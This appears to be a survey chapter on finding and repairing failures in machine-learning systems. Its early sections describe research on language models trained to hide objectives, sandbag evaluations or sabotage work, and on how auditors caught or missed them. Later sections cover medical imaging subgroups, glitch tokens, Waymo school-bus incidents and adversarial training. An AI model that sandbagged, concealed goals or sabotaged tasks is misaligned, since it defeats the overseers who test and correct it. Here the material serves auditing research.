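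Sometimes the investigator drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

The scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. The list of 14 behaviours is also public. An investigator that named any ten of them without asking any questions would be right 71% of the time on average, better than any tool in the table. If future investigators learn the list from their training data, their scores will be a weaker measure of their ability to find an unknown flaw.

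### Methods that retrain the model

Sheshadri and colleagues' tools leave the target's parameters unchanged. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. They trained a single adapter on nearly 600 versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, to produce the right description for every version. They then attached it to models whose behaviour had not been part of its training.

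The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so it isn't clear how large the adapter's advantage is. The adapter produced a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models, but a developer who doesn't already know the answer has to pick the correct description out of the incorrect ones, which makes the result less useful.

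Another method compares the suspect model with a public model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on a small set of harmless texts. This should teach it the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not a flaw that those texts never trigger. They then run both models on new prompts, and a large difference in activations suggests a hidden behaviour. They report that this works reliably without knowledge of the trigger. The tester still needs a suitable public model, and the new prompts must include some that trigger the behaviour.

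### Audits for a hidden objective

A language model may also have many faults that serve one purpose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

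Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a reconstruction of this model with 52 planted behaviours. Across 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never described the objective that connected them. A developer who had only the 16 descriptions might treat the behaviours as separate problems and have no reason to look for the other 36.

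An automated agent can repeat such an audit without knowing the answer from earlier runs, which a human team can't do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

### Including models without the flaw

The 2025 audit did not include any models without a planted flaw. Such a test can't measure false alarms, and it gives investigators good reason to keep looking until they find something. In ordinary use, investigators also have to decide whether there is a flaw to find.

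A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it is able to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and a second team had to identify which ones sandbagged. Any of the five could also have harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

After up to 160 person-hours, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models. Calling every model innocent would have got three right. The harmless oddities made innocent models look suspicious and also caused false alarms in a method that examined the models' activations.

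In a second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on one correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. But their results are good evidence that an investigator who finds every planted flaw may still be unable to tell a flawed model from a sound one.

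Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to the same two sandbagging models. The models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for models with other planted faults. With a few hundred replies, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the 15.8% is an average, and a tester examining one unfamiliar model also needs to know how much the false-alarm rate varies between models.

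An audit at Anthropic went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without this training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who normally reviews such audits had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32.

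The agent's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Average accuracy has the same problem, because a few serious failures hardly change it.

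The two audits differed in how hard the flaws were to find. Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, while Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide anything. One saboteur mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning. The Anthropic result therefore supports only the claim that this procedure can catch a model that sabotages openly.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

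Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and output, so real debugging may be much harder. Their patch and style triggers nearly always worked, whereas a natural flaw might cause an error only occasionally. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that training a language model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal representations, while a fault that develops gradually over ordinary training may be more spread out.

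Planted flaws may also be too hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers resemble models a malicious developer would build to fool an evaluator. A model that began to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, for instance if it wrote out its reasons. So it is unclear whether detection rates are higher or lower for planted flaws than for natural ones.

Some planted flaws may not take hold. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every target showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did, but this is a low standard. If only half of the targets in a test clearly showed their intended behaviour, an investigator that found the flaw only in those targets would score 50%, even though it had found every flaw that was clearly present.

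A search can also find a real flaw that nobody planted, which the scoring then counts as a mistake. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a competition in which entrants knew the outputs of planted trojans and had to recover the triggers. The best entries recovered about 16% of them, roughly what one could achieve by sampling sentences similar to the known examples. Entrants also found other text that produced the same outputs, and they had trouble telling these accidental triggers from the planted ones, though both matter equally to a developer.

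Researchers who build these tests mostly accept the objections and defend a more limited use. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which added four trojans with secret triggers to the original 12, calls such tests "a basic sanity check". On this view, a method that can't find a strong, simple flaw is unlikely to find a subtle one of the same kind. That seems right, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the method may depend on traces that only planted flaws leave. To address this, Sheshadri and colleagues plant the same behaviour in several ways, which at least shows when a tool works with only one of them.

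Another reply is to use the same tools on networks without planted flaws. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading language models and found deception and attempts to undermine human oversight, among other behaviours. This shows that automated investigation can find natural flaws too, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Casper and colleagues came closer to measuring how often a search misses natural flaws. They collected nine copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that earlier researchers had designed by hand, and checked whether their automated search could find attacks that caused the same errors. It did so for all nine, usually with objects similar to the originals. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, so the search can't have relied on traces left by planting. But people had already found all nine, and weaknesses that people haven't noticed may also be harder for the search to find.

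## Failures observed in use

A failure that turns up in ordinary data or in a working system is a natural one. It is harder to tell how common the failure is, how many similar failures went unnoticed, and whether a planned search would have found it sooner.

### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem mentioned earlier by looking through a network's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the network, which was trained to recognise 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain, and the researchers measured the network's performance on each group.

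A network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs already treated with a drain, but only 0.77 for those without one. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. This didn't show in the overall AUC because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

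Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. One label, such as "lung cancer", covers several kinds of case that look different, and nobody has labelled them separately. If experts can list the kinds in advance, they can label the test data by kind. The researchers did this for a network that detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About 7 of the missed fractures were in the neck of the thigh bone, although fractures there made up only 13% of the total.

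A low score on a subgroup can also come from bad labels. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a network's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, so the network had learned from many wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this weakness unlikely to matter to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding.

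Slice discovery could have pointed to the drains without anyone examining the errors first. When the researchers applied k-means to the network's embeddings of the collapsed-lung images, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. Somebody would still have had to look at the images to see what distinguished the clusters. The same method hardly separated the known subgroups of the bone X-rays. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

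Less visible differences are harder to find this way. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how an image was taken. Its embeddings may then barely reflect a difference that still lowers accuracy, and hospital records often omit such differences too.

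Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the drain problem but did not repair the network. They recommend that developers measure and report performance on subgroups. This requires new labels only for the test set, but someone has to know which subgroups to label. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes that as a gap, because training methods meant to protect groups the network handles badly typically assume the groups are known or can be approximated.

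### Unmodified photographs that defeat classifiers

Reviewing errors on an existing test set revealed hidden subgroups. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead collected new photographs that image classifiers get wrong. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they gathered pictures that people had uploaded and tagged, and ran a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on them. They discarded every picture for which the classifier's label matched the tag or was wrong with low confidence, then removed by hand those showing several objects. The remaining 7,500 photographs, from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, make up ImageNet-A.

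ResNet-50 must do very badly on this set, because the researchers kept only images that it confidently misclassified. But DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the selection, also got only about 2% right, roughly 90 percentage points below its usual accuracy. The two networks therefore share many weaknesses on ordinary photographs, much as adversarial perturbations often work on more than one network.

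The 2% doesn't show how often DenseNet-121 errs in normal use, because the researchers discarded the pictures that ResNet-50 got right.

Their filter is itself an easy way to search for failures, since anyone with a large tagged collection can run a network on it and keep the images where a confident prediction differs from the tag. A person must then check those images, because some of the tags will be wrong. A pixel attack would not have found these photographs, since it only makes small changes to an image that the network already gets right.

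Hendrycks and colleagues found that existing data augmentation methods hardly helped and that training on other public datasets gave limited gains. Changes to the networks' design looked more promising.

Much larger and more varied training data later greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 77.1%, while a ResNet-101 with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 2.7%. In 2022, Yu and colleagues at Google reported 90.2% for CoCa, another model trained on images and text.

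These scores show that the newer models have overcome most of ResNet-50's weaknesses. The scores are poor evidence about the newer models' own weaknesses, because nobody selected the photographs to be hard for those models. A developer who wants to find the current model's weaknesses should rerun the filter with that model.

### Tokens that a language model barely saw

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary with a program that finds common strings in a large body of text and gives them their own tokens. If they then train the model on different text, some of those tokens may hardly ever appear in it.

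Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across the best-known example in 2023 while studying how token embeddings cluster. Some strange strings had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat the name, it output "distribute".

The arithmetic of training explains why such tokens leave a trace in the parameters. A model scores each possible next token v by multiplying its internal state h by an output vector u_v. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for that vector is

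$$\nabla_{u_v} \text{loss} = (p_v - t_v)\, h$$

where p_v is the probability the model gives to v, and t_v is 1 if v really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, t_v is always 0. Training then pushes its vector away from h at every step, and does the same to every other token that never occurs. The vectors of these tokens therefore drift in similar directions and end up resembling each other.

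In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo search automatically for under-trained tokens. They compare each token's output vector with those of tokens known to be unused, then ask the model to repeat the closest matches. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a very low probability even when the prompt plainly calls for it. They also check the vocabulary for tokens that no ordinary text can produce. *GlitchMiner* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) later used gradients to look for the tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to write next.

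This failure was unusually easy to catch in advance. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a tester could have asked the model to repeat each one and checked the output against the token. Counting how often each token occurs in the training text would have taken even less work. Neither check covers failures that require a particular combination of tokens, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

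Developers can prevent the problem by building the vocabulary from the model's training text, or by removing unused tokens before training. OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4 no longer has a single token for the username, but a new vocabulary can contain other under-trained tokens, so developers need to repeat the check for each model.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

The school-bus case involved a whole system on public roads. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children and stay stopped while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

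Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an older part of the software, meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and to an update released on 20 August that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding up the school bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

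Waymo's monitoring recorded a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, about a week after the update had become widespread. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after the media reported an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA had evidence of only that incident, but judged earlier ones likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. The school district had documented 19 by 24 November, according to an NHTSA email (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

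A simulated scene could have revealed the fault before the update reached the road, if it ran long enough for the car to stop and then start again. It is easy to specify that once the car has stopped, it must not move until the bus retracts its arm. A test on single pictures would probably have missed the fault, because the car could recognise the bus correctly and still drive on. Waymo's recall report does not describe what tests the August update had passed.

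Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The Austin district had asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying it believed the fix was sufficient.

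The violations continued, and Austin had documented 23 by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

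In this incident the car broke the same rule, but the preliminary account points to a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. A simulation designed around the first fault would have missed this cause unless it included wrong answers from the assistant. Adaptive stress testing, described earlier, could treat a wrong answer as one of the disturbances, with a probability based on how often assistants make mistakes.

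In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

This proves that the fix did not end the violations, but they may have become rarer. The faulty update was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and there have been perhaps 36 weeks of school since. If, for example, 40 of 100 incidents fell in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have dropped from 4.4 to 1.7, even though most incidents came after the fix. The real numbers aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026),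 a blog post about the inquiry, reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential.

### Unknown numbers of trials

The school-bus incidents show that the fault can occur on real roads, near children, with all the system's safeguards running, which a laboratory test leaves open. A single incident is enough to show this, and a single incident after a repair shows that the repair was incomplete.

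Counts of such incidents are much less informative, because they depend on how closely people look for them. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so a city without them could have just as many violations and report none. Waymo's claim of no citations since March has a similar weakness, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the authorities to act on it. Schools were also closed for part of that time. Publicity can raise a count by making people look harder.

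The number of trials is often missing too, as it was from the car detector's error table, and without it nobody can turn a count of violations into a failure rate. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, but one can't tell from that figure how many of the buses were stopped with their signals on.

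Even with a complete record and no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. With few trials, it could be much higher. If the 19 violations that Austin had documented by November were independent and none led to a collision, the chance of a collision each time a car passes a bus could still be as high as 15%.

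Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 video frames from ten drives and finds no failures. If the frames within a drive always succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the share of drives with failures could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the trials. If 100 of 10,000 independent trials took place in heavy rain and no trial failed, the failure rate in heavy rain could still be as high as about 3%. If no trials took place in heavy rain, the record sets no limit on the failure rate there.

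The same rule gives the number of trials needed to check a repair. If a car used to pass one stopped bus in 1,000, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. A large fleet could log that many within weeks, but someone would have to check every encounter instead of waiting for complaints. The result would also hold only for the software tested, since the next update could introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 update did.

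## Adding found failures to the training data

Once a search has found inputs that a network gets wrong, a developer can add them to the training data with the right labels and retrain the network. The network will usually do better on those inputs, but it is harder to tell whether it will also do better on similar inputs that nobody has found yet.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training makes the search part of the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues replaced each loss in the usual average with the worst loss that any change δ in the perturbation set Δ can cause:

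$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta}\; \text{loss}(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step keeps the parameters θ fixed and runs PGD on each image in a small batch to find a change that raises the loss. The outer step keeps those changes fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The inner step then runs on the next batch with the updated θ.

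The outer step treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although a different one may become the worst when θ changes. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If one perturbation gives a loss of 3 and every other gives at most 1, a tiny change in θ won't alter which is worst, so the slope of the loss at that perturbation is enough to update θ. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. In practice, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

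### Compute and lost accuracy

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each update on CIFAR-10. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the update itself, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

A one-step attack would reduce this to about twice the usual amount, but networks trained that way can end up with no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) studies catastrophic overfitting, in which this resistance collapses suddenly during training. In one run with a limit of 16/255, the collapse happened in the ninth pass through the training data. Lin links it to training perturbations that no longer mislead the network, and finds that suppressing these perturbations can prevent it.

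Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Small networks did much worse, and some that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. In the earlier example, the sum of 10,000 weak measurements reveals the label y until an attacker shifts them all slightly. If we add one strong measurement that equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise, ordinary training would still rely on the weak measurements. The best classifier under attack uses only the strong one, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs is 90%.

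A developer can choose how much accuracy to give up. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, describe an established variant called TRADES, which minimises

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{KL}\bigl(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

The KL term measures how much the predicted probabilities change when an attacker alters the image. A larger β gives more weight to robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. The KL term doesn't use the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

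Singh and colleagues' own method aims to improve both kinds of accuracy by separating the classes more clearly. It is meant to remove the part of an image's logits z that overlaps with the logits z′ of the nearest example from another class. They report results competitive with leading methods on four image collections. However, their formula subtracts a multiple of z itself:

$$\tilde{z} = z - \lambda\, \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|^2}\, z$$

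This multiplies all the logits by the same number. If that number is positive, the label with the highest score stays the same. The method may still work, but their explanation of why it works is doubtful.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It handled smaller changes at least as well, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the limit rose above 0.3. The training objective doesn't penalize errors on changes outside Δ, so a developer has to decide in advance which changes matter.

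The same network also withstood many attacks limited by Euclidean distance, even at a distance of 4.5. The overlap between the two sets of allowed perturbations makes this less surprising. A change of length 4.5 could shift all 784 pixels by 0.16, which is well within the limit used in training, or turn about 20 pixels from black to white, which is far outside it. Mądry and colleagues ran this test only with PGD, and a different attack might have found more errors.

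### Questions written to fool a model

Defining a perturbation set is harder for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore often pay people to write inputs that fool a model. A fair test of this approach needs a comparison group of writers who produce ordinary inputs.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran such a test as a randomised experiment with three groups of writers. The first group tried to fool the language model BERT, the second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. Everyone wrote five questions about each passage, which was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and marked the answers in the text. Writers in the first two groups earned $0.75 per passage, plus $0.15 for each question the model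 got wrong.

The researchers made one training set from the BERT group's questions that had fooled BERT and another from a random sample of all the group's questions. They matched both with ordinary questions about the same passages. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They then added each set to an original 23,100 questions and trained RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, on the combined data. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

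| Test questions | Original data only | With questions that fooled BERT | With random questions from the same writers | With ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 15.7 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 16.1 |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 37.2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 40.2 |
| SQuAD | 61.9 | 58.2 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| NewsQA | 38.6 | 33.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| TriviaQA | 47.5 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 48.0 |

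Training on the questions that fooled BERT improved scores on tests made in a similar way but mostly lowered them on other tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on 12 existing question collections that differed from the training data, including the last four in the table. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score on 10 of the 12, while adding ordinary questions raised it on 8.

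Kaushik and colleagues found that the bonus changed what people asked. Each set had 1,130 held-out questions. The ordinary set had 148 that began with "when", the random sample from the BERT group had 103, and the set that had fooled BERT had 50. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers avoided them. Keeping only the successful questions then removed most of the remaining "when" questions. In the weighted loss, a third of the total weight went to this unusual mixture of questions.

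Wrong labels may have made this worse. Suppose 5% of questions have a wrong reference answer, and the model appears to fail on all of those and really fails on 25% of the others. Then 17% of its apparent failures are on questions with wrong reference answers. The researchers had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. They discarded all the work of writers who made too many mistakes, but some wrong answers probably remained.

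### Twenty rounds of collection

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* by continuing for 20 rounds. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group of writers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third saw no model. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, all about the same ten paragraphs.

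For the test set, experts wrote 1,000 statements about those paragraphs without using a model. The researchers dropped 21 that people found too ambiguous. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but adding more of it soon helped little. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the first group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The better model's highest accuracy was 84.4%, so the other must have reached about 79%. People were right 93.2% of the time.

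The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement with Kaushik and colleagues, who collected data only once. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had already reported that models became more robust over three rounds. But retraining between rounds can't explain all of the disagreement, because after 20 rounds even the data written against the unchanged model worked better than ordinary data.

Wallace and colleagues also had far more data per passage, with about 700 training statements for each paragraph, compared with about three questions per passage in Kaushik and colleagues' set of questions that fooled BERT. With 700 statements, writers can cover most of what somebody might ask about a paragraph, and ordinary writers probably repeat themselves after a while. The bonus gives people a reason to look for something new. The statements written against the retrained model did use a wider vocabulary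 and were less similar to one another.

Wallace and colleagues also kept statements that had failed to fool the model, so their data was closer to Kaushik and colleagues' random questions than to the questions that fooled BERT, and the random questions did much less harm. They had at least three other people check every label, so fewer labels were wrong.

The two studies agree more closely on unfamiliar test material. On two existing test sets that use other paragraphs, models trained on Wallace and colleagues' three kinds of data had similar accuracy, and none was clearly better than the starting model. Their result therefore supports collecting failures in many rounds for a narrow task that the developer can cover thoroughly, but it is little evidence that the model became better at reasoning about text in general.

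The data also helped less when the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on it. ALBERT's accuracy was 85.8% with the first group's data and 83.1% with ordinary data, so it made 16% fewer errors with the first group's data. Some of the original advantage was probably specific to the model the writers were trying to fool. Statements written to fool a model also cost about twice as much as ordinary ones.

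### Searching for rare failures of a text filter

Average accuracy is a poor measure of progress when a single error could be a disaster. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) instead measured how long people took to find a new failure. As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, they had a language model continue a short story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt.

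The researchers collected failures in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, about half of which described injuries. A language model then paraphrased the failures, which gave another 12,514 examples. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so the training set stayed at 166,210 items.

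| Classifier | Minutes to find a failure with the tool | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 | 20 |
| After all three rounds | 26 | 44 |

Assuming contractors tried new sentences at the same speed before and after training, about half as many of their attempts succeeded afterward. A contractor with the tool could still find a failure in less than half an hour. Most of the attacks that worked on the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, so they mainly exploited old weaknesses that training had not fixed.

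The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst of ten examples for the original classifier mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst of ten for the final one implied that a character's father had died. But the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found failures that described direct injuries. The search times therefore depend on who is searching and which tricks they know.

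On 2,447 ordinary injurious examples, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm ordinary performance, but with so few misses the test could hardly have shown a change in either direction. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The rate was low largely because the classifier used a strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely affected the quality of the stories because the story generator could try again. The same threshold would do more harm in a system that can't easily replace a blocked output.

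### Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs' tricks

The board game Go should be a favourable case for this kind of repair. The rules limit what an attacker can do and clearly determine who won, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. They also learn by playing against themselves, so they already train against an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Training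 this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The researchers blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. They then trained another adversary, which discovered the cyclic attack. In this attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the version with the new rule, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. Against the version without the rule, it won 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but expert players can learn the cyclic attack and use it against KataGo.

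KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The original adversary never beat the retrained KataGo. But after they trained the adversary further against this new version, using 8% as much computation as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games.

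For the second defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo and the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The table gives the results of new attacks on the first two defences.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
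|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Offers of stones that KataGo should refuse to make | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, after further training of the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by an adversary that had not taken part | 512 | 81% |

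In the attack in the first row, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The attack in the last row used less than 5% as much computation as the defence, but it became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Both defences therefore made attacks harder, but neither removed the underlying weakness.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. Cyclic attacks beat this program too, so the convolutional design can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is a cause, since a program that always plays a copy of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its errors in judging when a ring is safe.

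### Fixing a whole class of failures

The new cyclic attacks differed from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These details hardly matter to a person, who can learn the general danger from a few games. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings instead.

The difference has a large effect over many rounds. Suppose a class of failures has 1,000 variants. If each round of retraining fixes only the variant the search found, 991 remain after nine rounds. If each round fixes half of the remaining variants, about two remain. The Go results look more like the first case, though the defended programs became harder to beat when they searched deeply.

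Retraining is more likely to fix a whole class of failures when the search can reach most of them. PGD can start from any point within a small limit on pixel changes and attack each training image again every time it is used, and the resulting robustness partly carries over to new images. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues' writers could cover much of what there was to say about ten paragraphs. Go has far too many possible positions for a search to cover most of them, so the program has to learn the general idea from a small sample.

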